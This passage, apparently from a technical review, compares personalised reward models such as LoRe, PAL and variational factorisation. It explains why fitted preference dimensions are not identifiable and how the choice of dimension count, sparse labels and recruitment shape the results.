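Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified PAL, that the number of labels needed from each person grows with K instead of with the length of the embedding. The result requires the number of annotators to be at least on the order of that length squared, or about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the proof gives little reason to expect that a dataset with 1,500 people is large enough.

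### Variational factorisation: annotators with few labels

LoRe, PReF and PAL give each annotator a weight vector that looks equally exact whether it is based on four labels or 400. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each annotator by a bell curve. Its centre is the best guess about the person's taste, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is.

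A neural network turns each of the annotator's comparisons into a bell curve that estimates their taste. The method combines these curves, giving narrower ones more influence. If one curve is centred at 2 with variance 1 and another at 0 with variance 4, the combined curve is centred at 1.6 with variance 0.8. Each of the K shared tastes also has a bell curve, and the annotator gets more weight on tastes whose curves are closer to the combined curve in centre and width. These weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the sign constraint applies here as well. The network computes a new annotator's weights directly from a few labels, without any fitting.

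During training, the method also moves predictions towards 50% when the shared tastes conflict, by dividing the log-odds by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the tastes' separate log-odds. Suppose two tastes give log-odds of 4 and −4, and an annotator's weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 2, which is a probability of 88%. Since s² is 12, the adjusted log-odds are 0.84, which is a probability of 70%.

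Neither device quite measures how sure one can be about a person. The combined curve gets narrower with every label, even when the labels conflict. Two comparisons with estimates of 3 and −3 give the same combined curve as two with estimates of 0, if the variances are the same. The network can't correct for this because it processes one comparison at a time. The adjustment for conflicting tastes doesn't distinguish someone with a settled blend of tastes from someone whose taste is unknown.

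Estimating an annotator's preferences partly from other people's labels is sensible for predicting choices when the annotator has supplied only a few labels, but it is riskier for comparing populations. If annotators in one country supply fewer labels each, their estimates depend more on patterns learned from everyone else, and the country can look more typical than it is.

A simpler way to borrow from other annotators is to learn one initial weight vector for everyone, as Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *One Adapts to Any*. Their model is still the usual weighted sum. Training splits each person's labels into two parts. It adjusts that person's weights for a few steps on one part, then uses the errors on the other part to improve the initial weights and the basis. It also gives extra influence to annotators whose choices are hard to predict, so that unusual preferences aren't neglected.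 But careless annotators are hard to predict too, so their noise may also get extra influence.

### Clusters: a few types of annotator

Cluster models assign each annotator to one cluster instead of giving them continuous weights. In LoRe's terms, each annotator's weight vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so everyone in a cluster has the same reward function.

Researchers can cluster annotators by how much they agree with one another. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, whose texts had been labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. They measured each pair of annotators' agreement on the texts both had labelled. For tasks with one label per text, they used Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group annotators who agreed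 with one another. In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this produced three clusters from 11 annotators. The method needs an anonymous ID number for each annotator but no information about their backgrounds.

Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one text, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. This is convenient for training a classifier, but the labelling budget then determines the number of types. Three labels per text lead to three clusters whether the annotators hold two outlooks or ten. If people are spread evenly along a scale, k-means will still divide them at arbitrary boundaries.

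Agreement clustering also needs annotators to share many items. In Community Alignment, with ten annotators per shared prompt, an average pair of annotators would have only about 0.02 prompts in common, so most pairs would have no shared prompts on which to measure agreement.

### Decomposed Reward Models: dimensions without annotators

Decomposed Reward Models also produce a set of dimensions that can be weighted for each person, but finding these dimensions doesn't require knowing who made which choice. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, took about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and for each subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They then ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the direction in which the differences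 vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward, so an embedding of 4,096 numbers yields 4,096 rewards.

These directions describe variation among responses, not among people, so a dataset from a single annotator would yield just as many. Even the annotators' choices hardly affect the directions. A choice determines only the sign of a difference, and the sign cancels when PCA multiplies the difference by itself. Reversing every choice would therefore leave the components exactly the same. Reversing only some would affect them only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts first.

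The ranking of the components can be equally misleading. Suppose length and frankness vary independently across pairs of responses, with a variance of 25 for length and 1 for frankness. PCA ranks length first, with 96% of the variance, even if all annotators agree about length and disagree only about frankness.

The connection Luo and colleagues derive between the components and ordinary preference learning is weaker than the approximate one they claim. Their derivation leaves one constant unspecified, which works out to −1/4. With a negative constant, the only solution to their equation is a preference of zero.

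After PCA has found the components, the method takes a small set of a new person's choices and gives more weight to the components that individually predict those choices well. The weights can partly describe the person, but only in terms of directions that PCA found without any information about how people differ. PReF's SVD uses almost the same algebra on a table whose rows are annotators, so its patterns show which annotators answer alike.

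### Matching the model to the data

| Model | How annotators can differ | What the data need |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Proportions of shared tastes | Annotator IDs; one label per item is enough |
| PReF | Direction and strength of each preference | Annotator IDs and several annotators per item |
| PAL | Preferred location | Annotator IDs and responses on both sides of people's ideals |
| Variational factorisation | Proportions, with uncertainty | Annotator IDs; suited to few labels each |
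| Agreement clusters | Type | Annotator IDs and many items in common |
| Decomposed Reward Models | Not modelled | Comparisons without IDs |

Each item in PRISM has only one label, so annotators cannot be clustered by agreement and PReF cannot be initialised with an SVD. That leaves LoRe, PAL and variational factorisation. Community Alignment has some items labelled by several annotators, but its annotator-by-item matrix is probably too sparse for an SVD to give more than a rough starting point. Each of its choices among four responses is also better modelled as one choice than as three independent comparisons. HH has no annotator IDs, so Decomposed Reward Models are the only usable method in the table, and they cannot show how its annotators differ.

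A weighted sum with signed weights and a separate shared term is probably the best default for comparing populations. It allows people to want opposite things and to care to different degrees, and its remaining dimensions describe only disagreement. PAL is worth trying if annotators seem to prefer moderate responses. A simple way to check is to use items with two opposite responses and a balanced one, like those in Zhang and colleagues' survey. If the three are evenly spaced on one dimension, then under a weighted sum annotators choose the balanced one at most a third of the time. Annotators who choose it much more often over many prompts probably have a preferred amount of whatever the dimension measures, unless the balanced responses are better written.

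Some datasets contain too little disagreement for any of these models to explain. In Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, more than one person labelled 12,487 of the training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict criteria annotators had to follow. They also found that PAL did well on this data even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal.

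## What the fitted dimensions leave undetermined

A fitted model gives each annotator a weight vector, such as annotator A's (3, 1) for frankness and gentleness. A different pair of features with different weights would predict every choice equally well, so these numbers can't be read as facts about A. Collecting more labels can't distinguish the two versions, because both would predict the new labels equally well.

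### The same predictions from different dimensions

In the earlier example, annotator A's reward is 3 × frankness + 1 × gentleness, and annotator B's is 1 × frankness + 3 × gentleness. The same rewards can be written using two new features, sincerity, defined as frankness plus gentleness, and bluntness, defined as frankness minus gentleness. A's reward is then 2 × sincerity + 1 × bluntness, and B's is 2 × sincerity − 1 × bluntness.

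The general argument uses a square table of numbers, R, whose columns are recipes for mixing the old features into new ones. Here R is [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so one new feature is the sum of the old ones and the other is their difference. R must be invertible, which means that another table, R⁻¹, undoes the mixing. If we multiply the features by R and each annotator's weights by R⁻¹, the two cancel:

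(features × R) × (R⁻¹ × weights) = features × weights

Every annotator's reward for every response stays the same, so the probability of every choice does too, including choices nobody has made yet. Here R⁻¹ is half of R, so A's weights become ((3 + 1)/2, (3 − 1)/2) = (2, 1) and B's become ((1 + 3)/2, (1 − 3)/2) = (2, −1). Almost any other R would work too. R contains K² numbers, where K is the number of dimensions, so a fit with eight dimensions leaves 64 numbers undetermined.

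Setting R to [[3, 1], [1, 3]] makes A's entire taste one feature and B's entire taste the other. The same two people then seem to have nothing in common:

| Features | A | B | What the weights suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankness, gentleness | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | Both value both qualities |
| Sincerity, bluntness | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | They agree on one and oppose each other on the other |
| A's taste, B's taste | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | They care about different things |

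Shenfeld and colleagues penalize squared weights, which limits the size of the weights but doesn't favor any one rotation of them, because rotating a weight vector leaves its length unchanged.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude that measurements on a single dimension of their fitted basis are meaningless. They say, for example, that a suitable R can make a dimension as similar as desired to a named concept. This is slightly overstated, because no dimension can resemble the concept more than the best mixture of all K dimensions does. Still, a researcher who tried enough mixtures could name a dimension after almost any concept that the basis partly covers.

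### What stays the same

Every version gives the same predicted reward differences for each annotator, the same rankings of responses, and the same items on which two annotators disagree. The span, which is the set of all rewards that some choice of weights could produce, also stays the same. So do some relationships between people. An annotator with weights (2, 2) on frankness and gentleness is halfway between A and B in all three versions, and two people with exactly opposite tastes remain opposites.

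The fit doesn't determine the names of the dimensions or how many people oppose each other on one of them. The similarity between weight vectors can also change. A common measure of it, the cosine, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For A and B it is 0.6 in the first two rows of the table and 0 in the third. Clustering annotators by their weights can therefore produce different groups from the same fit. Comparing their predicted log-odds on a fixed list of items avoids this, although the result then depends on the list.

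Eldagla and colleagues report only directions in embedding space that R cannot affect, such as the direction all annotators share. Even these can be poorly determined. When they split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted each separately, the shared directions from the two halves gave held-out responses very similar scores (correlation 0.92), but the cosine between the directions was only 0.37. This can happen when responses hardly vary in some directions. If franker responses are always longer by the same amount, a weight on frankness and a weight on length make the same predictions.

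Unfinished training can also make the fitted dimensions look undetermined. In ten runs that differed only in their random starting values, the shared directions had an average cosine of 0.82 between runs after 1,500 steps, when the loss was still falling, and 0.9999 after 10,000 steps.

### Order, sign and the average person

The order of the dimensions is arbitrary, and so is the sign of each one if weights can be negative. Three dimensions have six possible orders and eight combinations of signs, which makes 48 versions of the same fit. Researchers who average weights over several runs first need to match the order and signs of the dimensions across runs. Otherwise a weight of 2 in one run and −2 in another could average to zero and hide a strong preference.

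Models that separate a shared term from individual deviations have a further ambiguity, because different splits can give identical rewards. If the shared weights are (2, 2), A deviates by (1, −1) and B by (−1, 1). If the shared weights are instead (3, 1), A's weights become the norm and only B deviates, by (−2, 2).

Eldagla and colleagues settle this with one penalty on the size of the shared reward and another on the average squared size of the deviations. At their chosen strengths of 0.01 and 10, the split with the lowest total penalty sets the shared reward to 99.9% of the average individual reward. This is a sensible convention, but the average depends on who took part. In a sample of three people like A and one like B, the average weights are (2.5, 1.5), so B would look more unusual than in an evenly divided sample.

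### Firm values or consistent answers

The length of a weight vector is also ambiguous. An annotator with weights (6, 2) may care more than A or may only answer more consistently. Repeating questions doesn't show which, because under either explanation the annotator would contradict themselves about 3.5% of the time on the item that trades gentleness for frankness, compared with 21% for A. If people in one country label in a second language and misread more responses, their weights may shrink, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they hold their values less strongly.

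Dividing each vector by its length removes differences in consistency, but it also removes real differences in strength. Length also depends on which version of the dimensions is used. A's vector is 12% longer than that of the annotator with weights (2, 2) on frankness and gentleness when those two are the dimensions, but 41% longer when the dimensions are A's and B's own tastes.

### Dimensions at right angles

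To interpret individual dimensions, researchers need a rule that selects one version of the set. A common rule puts the dimensions at right angles and ranks them by how much of the data each reproduces, as an SVD does. Right angles alone still let the whole set rotate, which leaves 28 free angles when there are eight dimensions. The ranking fixes those angles unless two dimensions reproduce equal amounts of the data.

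Whether the two patterns tie depends on which items the researchers included. With one item of each kind, the SVD ranks what A and B share above what they disagree about. With four copies of the trade-off item, the two patterns tie, and the SVD could just as well return one pattern for A alone and one for B alone. With five copies, the disagreement ranks first.

Requiring the dimensions to be at right angles also misrepresents concerns that go together. If pious people tend to value respect for elders, the weights on these two concerns are correlated. If one dimension captures piety, the next can capture only the part of respect for elders that is unrelated to piety.

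### Weights that add up to one

LoRe's rule, that weights are non-negative and add up to 1, excludes any R that would break it. This still leaves a lot of room if all annotators are moderate. Suppose there are two tastes, traditional and secular, and every annotator's weight on the traditional one is between 0.3 and 0.7. Now replace the traditional taste with a blend that is 70% traditional and 30% secular, and the secular taste with the reverse blend. The predictions stay the same if each person's weight changes to:

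new weight = (old weight − 0.3) / 0.4

People who had 0.3 now have 0, and people who had 0.7 now have 1, so what was a population of moderates now runs from one extreme to the other. Moving the tastes further apart instead can squeeze the same people into the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

Annotators at the extremes remove only part of this freedom. If one person has a weight of 0 and another a weight of 1, the tastes can't move closer together without pushing somebody's weight out of range, but they can still move apart. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) contrasts such models with ones in which both tables are non-negative, which can be identifiable without any further requirement. Making LoRe's features non-negative would not help, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any choice.

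A smallest-volume rule can supply the missing requirement by choosing the tastes that are closest together among those that fit. The published LoRe objective has no such rule. Even with this rule, identifying two dimensions requires annotators at both extremes. For three or more, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) uses a weaker condition that doesn't require any annotator to have a pure taste. With three dimensions, each annotator is a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure tastes. The smallest convex shape around all the points must contain the circle that just touches the triangle's three sides, and the shape's boundary may meet the circle only where the circle touches those sides. Annotators with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, in all six possible orders, would be spread widely enough, but annotators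 with 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would not.

Under the smallest-volume rule, the most extreme annotators in the sample set the ends of the scale. In the two-taste example, the rule would give a weight of 1 to people whose true weight is 0.7. If one thoroughly traditional person then joined the study, those people's weights would fall to 0.57, although their preferences hadn't changed. If two countries were fitted separately, the weights in each would run from 0 to 1, even if one country was far more divided than the other.

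### Sparsity and varimax

Another approach is to look for a version in which most weights are near zero and a few are large. Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed in 1958, rotates the dimensions until the squared weights on each one vary as much as possible. For both frankness and gentleness, one of A and B has a squared weight of 9 and the other has 1. Rotating to sincerity and bluntness, with lengths unchanged, gives A and B equal squared weights on each dimension, 8 on one and 2 on the other. Varimax therefore selects frankness and gentleness, where the squared weights vary more.

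Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such a rotation discovers anything or only makes the output easier to read. Rohe and Zeng, in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020), argue that it can recover the true factors. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) explains that their result requires the factors to be independent and heavy-tailed (extreme values are more common than under a bell curve).

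Suppose each of two concerns matters intensely to a random tenth of people and not at all to everyone else. Nearly everyone who cares about either concern then cares about only one, so the right dimensions are easy to identify. If the weights instead follow bell curves with equal spread, every rotation looks the same and varimax cannot pick out the right one.

Varimax gives the wrong answer for an evenly divided society. Suppose everyone has a weight of 1 or −1 on each of two issues, with a quarter of people in each combination. All the squared weights are 1. Rotating by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, −1.41), so the squared weights become 2 or 0. Varimax selects this version because its squared weights vary more, but it makes each person seem to care about only one issue when everyone cares equally about both.

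Eldagla and colleagues apply an SVD to the annotators' deviations, then a varimax rotation, when they need interpretable dimensions. This makes the dimensions reproducible, because the result no longer depends on which R the fit produced. Whether the dimensions match real concerns still depends on how people's weights are distributed.

### Anchor items

Researchers can instead decide in advance what certain items, called anchors, measure. Suppose the responses in one anchor differ only by one unit of frankness, and those in another differ only by one unit of gentleness. Their feature differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the sincerity and bluntness version they would be (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the anchors exclude that version. K anchors are enough if no anchor's feature difference is a weighted sum of the others, because together they supply K² known numbers, as many as R leaves undetermined.

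The disadvantage is that the researchers have now chosen the dimensions instead of learning them from disagreement. Any unintended difference between an anchor's two responses, such as length, also becomes part of the dimension.

The experiments in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* use six dimensions, all fixed in advance and taken from a questionnaire on moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each response has a preset score on each dimension. The fitted weights ordered pairs of responses the same way as the true weights 86% to 91% of the time. The weights have a clear meaning here, but the annotators were simulated, and the same six dimensions generated their choices.

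### How many items and comparisons

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, work out how much data an ideal-point model needs when every item's features are known beforehand. R then has nothing to mix. The model still has to learn each person's ideal point and a shared rule for measuring distance, which sets how much each feature and each pair of features counts. With d features, that rule contains D = d(d + 1)/2 numbers. Even if each answer revealed the exact difference between two squared distances, learning everything about N people would take at least:

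- D + d + 1 items
- d comparisons from each person
- D + dN comparisons in total

With ten features, the minimum is 66 items. One person would need to make 65 comparisons, but 100 people would need only 1,055 in total, or fewer than 11 each. These minimums may not be enough, because poorly chosen pairs can repeat the same information. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the minimums rise to about 8.4 million items and 4,096 comparisons per person. Compressing the embedding to ten learned features would not solve the problem, because the guarantee applies only to features known in advance.

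Real choices are noisy and show only which response someone preferred. Canal and colleagues prove that the estimates still approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, if choice probabilities follow a known curve such as the logistic function. Assuming a curve also sets the scale, so the proof doesn't distinguish a person with firm values from one who answers consistently.

A test of the model used 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, each described by lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Lightness counted most in the learned distance rule, in line with earlier research on the same data. The name "lightness" is justified because colour scientists had defined that dimension before anyone in the study stated a preference.

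### How varied the annotators must be

Both the annotators and the items have to vary. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a factored model that offers people responses and learns from their choices. Kang measures the total reward lost when the model recommends something other than a person's best response. According to the paper, this total stays bounded if and only if the annotators' weights span every direction that could change somebody's best response. Otherwise, in the worst case, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Weights that vary in all K directions are enough to keep the total bounded, and R doesn't affect whether the weights vary in all K directions.

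The "only if" part is weaker than it sounds. If everyone weighs frankness and gentleness equally, their choices provide no information about either feature separately, but none is needed because their best responses depend only on the sum. More generally, an error that no annotator's choices could reveal leaves all their rewards, and therefore their best responses, unchanged. Kang also assumes a closed and bounded set of possible models and a clear gap between each person's best and second-best response. Under those assumptions, the diversity condition appears to hold automatically, and the paper's result for labels collected in advance doesn't need it.

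A diverse sample matters more when the model has to predict the choices of people outside it. A model trained only on people who weigh frankness and gentleness equally has no basis for predicting what A will choose. Kang's simulations don't address this, since they test the model on the same artificial users it learns from.

### Populations with no items in common

Annotators' weights can be compared across populations only if something links the populations. Suppose A is French and judges only French items, while B is Brazilian and judges only Brazilian ones. If each item's features can take any value, a researcher can apply R to the Brazilian items and annotators and leave the French ones unchanged. B's weights change from (1, 3) to (2, −1), A's stay at (3, 1), and every prediction stays the same. A and B now appear to oppose each other on the second dimension, but that dimension represents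 gentleness for the French items and bluntness for the Brazilian ones.

Computing features from embeddings links the two countries because both use the same coefficient table, but the link can be weak. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, each dimension had more coefficients than there were training comparisons. Unless some embedding differences duplicate others, a table that large can produce any set of features for the training items. Researchers could therefore still rotate two groups separately without changing any training predictions, although predictions for new items would change.

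In principle, K items judged by both groups link the groups if the items' feature differences point in K independent directions. Any mixing of one group's dimensions must then apply to the other's as well. K people who judge both sets of items can also link the groups if their weights are independent. Noisy labels require more shared items or more of these people, and the shared items must mean the same thing in both countries.

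Eldagla and colleagues had all 60 of their artificial annotators judge responses from the same pool of 1,200, for a related reason. If each annotator had judged only responses written to suit them, a single direction that detected this match could have predicted every choice, and the test would not have measured individual taste.

### Rankings and value profiles

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a use for factored models that avoids most of these ambiguities. Fitted annotators serve as a jury. The system ranks candidate responses by each juror's reward, and a voting rule picks the winner. Neither mixing the dimensions nor lengthening a juror's weight vector changes these rankings.

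Adding up the jurors' rewards would be less safe than taking a vote. On the trade-off item, A's log-odds of 2 and B's of −2 cancel out. If A were replaced by someone whose weights are (6, 2), the total would favour the franker response, perhaps only because that person answers more consistently. In a vote, each juror would still count once. But the choice of voting rule can matter a great deal. In the paper's simulations, juries that mixed people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries usually reached the same result under all four voting rules on only one question out of three.

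Two parts of the method still depend on which version of the dimensions is used. When the system adds a new juror, it penalises the squared length of their weights. R can change which weights count as short, so a juror with few labels may end up with a different ranking. Penalising the size of the resulting reward, as Eldagla and colleagues do, avoids this. The paper also limits how far the jury can drift from the population's values, measured by the distance between weight directions. The distance between A and B is 0.89 when the dimensions are frankness and gentleness, but 1.41 when they are A's and B's own tastes. Limits calculated with different versions are therefore not comparable.

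A value profile depends entirely on which version of the dimensions the researcher uses. Under one version, B values frankness, but less than gentleness, while under another, A and B are opposed over bluntness. Good anchor items could justify choosing between these descriptions. Without them, a researcher can still tell B which responses they would probably choose and on which items they would probably disagree with A.

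## How many dimensions to keep, and how sampling shapes them

The number of dimensions, K, depends on how many labels the researchers collected, how noisy those labels are and whom they recruited. It can still look like a firmer finding than any value profile, because mixing the dimensions changes what they mean and which weights people get but leaves K the same.

### Adding dimensions until prediction gets worse

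Adding a dimension never worsens a model's best fit to its training labels, so that fit can't show when to stop. Researchers can instead hold out some choices, fit the model with one dimension, then two, then three, and compare how well each version predicts the held-out choices. Average log loss is a better guide than accuracy, because accuracy ignores overconfidence. Suppose an annotator chooses a certain kind of response 88% of the time. Models that give that response probabilities of 88% and 98% both get 88% of the choices right, but their average losses are 0.37 and 0.49. Extra dimensions often cause this overconfidence by fitting accidents in the training labels. If several versions predict about equally well, researchers usually keep the one with the fewest dimensions. They then need a third set of choices to measure its accuracy, because they used the held-out choices to select it.

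The winning K is the number of dimensions the data can support, which may be smaller than the number of ways in which people differ. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, annotators supplied fewer than four training comparisons each. Four choices are too few to estimate ten weights well, so a small K would best predict the choices hidden from training even if people differed in ten ways. When Luo and colleagues combined their PCA components to match a new preference, the best number of components also depended on the amount of data. With only three labels, fewer components could work better, but with more labels accuracy kept improving up to about 100 components.

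### Comparing real labels with shuffled ones

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, keeps a dimension only if it is larger than chance would produce. An SVD gives each pattern a singular value, which measures its overall size. The square of the singular value is the sum of the squares of the pattern's contributions to all the cells. For a table of annotators and items, the usual procedure, as *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets it out, is:

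1. Subtract each item's average label and run an SVD.
2. Shuffle the labels within each item's column, so that the item keeps its split of votes but the labels go to random annotators. Make 19 such tables and run an SVD on each.
3. Keep the first dimension if its singular value is larger than the first singular value of every shuffled table. Compare the second with the shuffled seconds, and so on, and stop at the first failure.

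If annotators' answers to different items are unrelated, the real table is like the shuffled ones and ranks above all 19 only 5% of the time. Subtracting the averages removes what all annotators have in common, so the method counts only the ways they disagree. In the earlier example, A and B together would have one dimension instead of two.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that, in a large table, this procedure keeps the dimensions that are clearly above the noise and drops those clearly below it. The proof requires each dimension to affect many items, so it doesn't cover a disagreement that appears on only three questions about abortion.

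Parallel analysis can also find too many dimensions if some annotators are noisier than others. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an artificial example with uneven noise in which parallel analysis selected eleven dimensions when only one was real. Shuffling spreads the noisiest annotators' errors over everybody, and evenly spread noise produces smaller singular values than concentrated noise, so the noise in the real data looks like a pattern by comparison. Filling blank cells with zeros causes the same problem, because an annotator with 100 labels then contributes about ten times as much noise as one with ten, and shuffling evens this out.

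Hong and colleagues instead leave each label in its cell and flip its sign at random. This breaks up real patterns but keeps each annotator's noise in place and the zeros at zero. With 19 flipped tables, the chance of finding a dimension in pure noise is again at most 5% if errors are symmetric around zero. Lopsided items break that condition. If 90% of people choose the first response, for example, subtracting the average leaves labels of 0.1 and −0.9. Hong and colleagues prove that in large tables the method can still find the right number of dimensions when errors are not symmetric.

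A strong dimension can hide a weaker one because shuffling scatters the strong dimension's variance without removing it. Suppose a table of 200 annotators and 500 items has a noise variance of 1 per cell, and a strong dimension adds 3. The shuffled tables then have a variance of 4, so their largest singular values are twice those from noise alone. A weaker dimension needs about 15 times as much variance to stand out as it would against noise alone. Subtracting the strong dimension and testing what remains can help, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that improved versions of parallel analysis, including sign flips, are still sensitive to strong dimensions.

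PRISM's table is unsuitable for either test because a column with only one label provides no information about how annotators' answers correlate. A researcher could instead shuffle the annotator IDs across choices, refit the whole model, and check whether the real IDs predict held-out choices better than the shuffled ones.

### Letting the model infer the number

Bayesian models can treat K as one more unknown. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. They used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the comments take the place of pupils and the annotators take the place of questions:

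P(annotator labels comment racist) = Φ(loading × severity − threshold)

Φ is an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic function. Severity is the comment's position on a dimension, the loading is how closely the annotator's labels follow that dimension, and the threshold is how strict the annotator is about using the label. Each annotator follows exactly one dimension. The model's starting guess about which annotators share a dimension is made without the labels. It works roughly as if annotators arrived one at a time and each either joined an existing dimension or started a new one, with a higher chance of joining dimensions that already had many members. Fitting the model to the labels then revises this guess.

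The model found two dimensions, with six annotators on one and four on the other. Comments' scores on the two dimensions correlated at 0.60, so the groups mostly agreed. The comments they disagreed on contained more political language.

Since no annotator can follow both dimensions, the dimensions are effectively two groups of annotators. People spread evenly along a scale might also be split into groups, as they would be with k-means. The inferred number depends on this rule and on the starting guess, so the method replaces the choice of K with other assumptions. All ten annotators had similar backgrounds, so the result isn't evidence about differences between populations.

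Separate thresholds are still useful because they keep strictness from appearing as a dimension. Two of the annotators had the same loading, 1.47, on the same dimension, but their thresholds were 2.03 and 0.03. They rank comments in the same order, but for a comment of average severity, the model gives the first annotator a 2% chance of labelling it racist and the second a 49% chance.

### The smallest dimension a table can reveal

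Even the best rule for choosing K can't recover a dimension that the noise has swamped. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out where this happens for an SVD of a large table. With n annotators, m items and a noise variance of 1/m in each cell, a dimension leaves a visible trace only if its singular value is above (n/m)^(1/4). Rescaling the noise variance to 1 multiplies this limit by √m, which gives:

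smallest detectable singular value = (n × m)^(1/4)

For 200 annotators and 500 items, the limit is 100,000^(1/4), or about 17.8. Its square, 316, divided by the 100,000 cells is about 0.3% of the noise variance per cell. A full table can therefore reveal quite faint disagreements.

Blank cells make this much harder. *Optimal Shrinkage of Singular Values Under Random Data Contamination* (Barash and Gavish, 2017) shows that if cells are blank at random, the limit rises by a factor of 1/√(share filled). The last column of this table expresses the limit in terms of choices on items where people would otherwise split evenly.

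| Cells filled | Smallest detectable singular value | Share of noise variance | Typical effect on an annotator's 50% choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.8 | 0.3% | Moves it to 53% or 47% |
| 20% | 39.8 | 1.6% | Moves it to 56% or 44% |
| 5% | 79.5 | 6.3% | Moves it to 62% or 38% |

For Community Alignment, which has 3,603 annotators and 2,582 shared prompts with ten annotators per prompt, the same formula gives about 12% of the noise variance. This figure is probably optimistic, since the theory is for tables with many labels in every row and column. Models that use embeddings may find weaker dimensions because they combine information from similar items.

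Concentrating labels on fewer items lowers the limit. If 200 annotators give 5,000 labels across 500 items, 5% of the cells are filled and the limit is 6.3%. The same 5,000 labels on 100 items fill 25% of the cells and lower the limit to 2.8%. But a dimension found on 100 items may be specific to those items.

The limits apply to a dimension's true singular value, but the values that an SVD reports are larger because they include noise. In the full table of 200 by 500, noise alone produces a largest singular value of about √200 + √500, or 36.5. A researcher who kept everything above the limit of 17.8 would keep dozens of dimensions made of noise. A real dimension 20% above the limit raises the largest observed value only from 36.5 to 37.1. The estimated weights for that dimension would correlate at only about 0.6 with annotators' true weights, so they would describe individual annotators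 poorly. At twice the limit, the correlation is about 0.9.

### How recruitment changes the dimensions

Researchers usually rank dimensions by how much annotators vary on them, and this variation depends on who takes part. Suppose countries X and Y have the same average weights on religion and privacy, but the variance of the religion weights is 4 in X and 1 in Y, while the variance of the privacy weights is 1 in X and 4 in Y.

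| Recruited from X / Y | Variance on religion | Variance on privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% / 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% / 60% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Changing the two countries' shares of the sample from 60/40 to 40/60 swaps the leading dimension, even though no annotator's views have changed. A study that kept only one dimension would report that people differ over religion in one case and over privacy in the other. At 50/50, the two issues tie. Researchers can check whether the ranking depends on recruitment by fitting each country separately or by giving the countries fixed shares in the analysis.

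Recruitment can also create a leading dimension out of a difference between countries. Suppose the variance on every issue is 1 within each country, but the countries' averages on religion differ by 4. The pooled variance on religion is then:

1 + (share from X) × (share from Y) × 4²

This is 5 if the countries have equal shares and 1.76 if the shares are 5% and 95%. Religion comes first in both cases, even though people within either country differ no more about religion than about anything else. If everyone in each country agreed completely about religion, the pooled variance at equal shares would still be 4, and religion would still come first while reflecting only the difference between the countries.

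To check for this, researchers can subtract each country's average from its annotators' weights before ranking the dimensions, and report the gap between countries separately. The gap may be a real difference in outlook, or it may come from translation or from items that mean different things in the two countries (a lack of measurement invariance).

A small minority, by contrast, adds little variance to a dimension. If half the annotators have a weight of 1 on an issue and half have −1, the variance is 1. If only 2% have −1, the variance is 4 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.08. A model that keeps only the largest dimensions therefore drops this one first, even though the two groups disagree just as strongly as in the even split. In a sample of 200, the minority is four people. With a typical feature difference of one unit per item and 5% of cells filled, four people would be just above the detection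 limit and three would be below it. This is only a rough guide, because the theory assumes that a dimension involves many annotators.

Recruiting more of the minority helps. If the minority made up 20% of the sample, the variance would be 0.64, although researchers would have to reweight the results before describing the population. A random sample of 27 people, about the size of PRISM's smaller country studies, has a 58% chance of including nobody from a 2% minority. If that happened, no model could find the minority's view.

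### Patterns that look like extra dimensions

Some apparent dimensions come from the form of the data. For example, items can differ in the share of people who choose a given response, which psychologists call item difficulty. Suppose people differ only in how strict they want answers to be. On two items, the same 80% of people choose the stricter response. On two others, where the stricter response is much harsher, only 20% choose it, and they are the same people both times and part of the 80%. Items with the same split then have a correlation of 1, while items with different splits have a correlation of 0.25. Factoring these correlations gives two dimensions, with 62.5% and 37.5% of the variance, although people differ in only one way.

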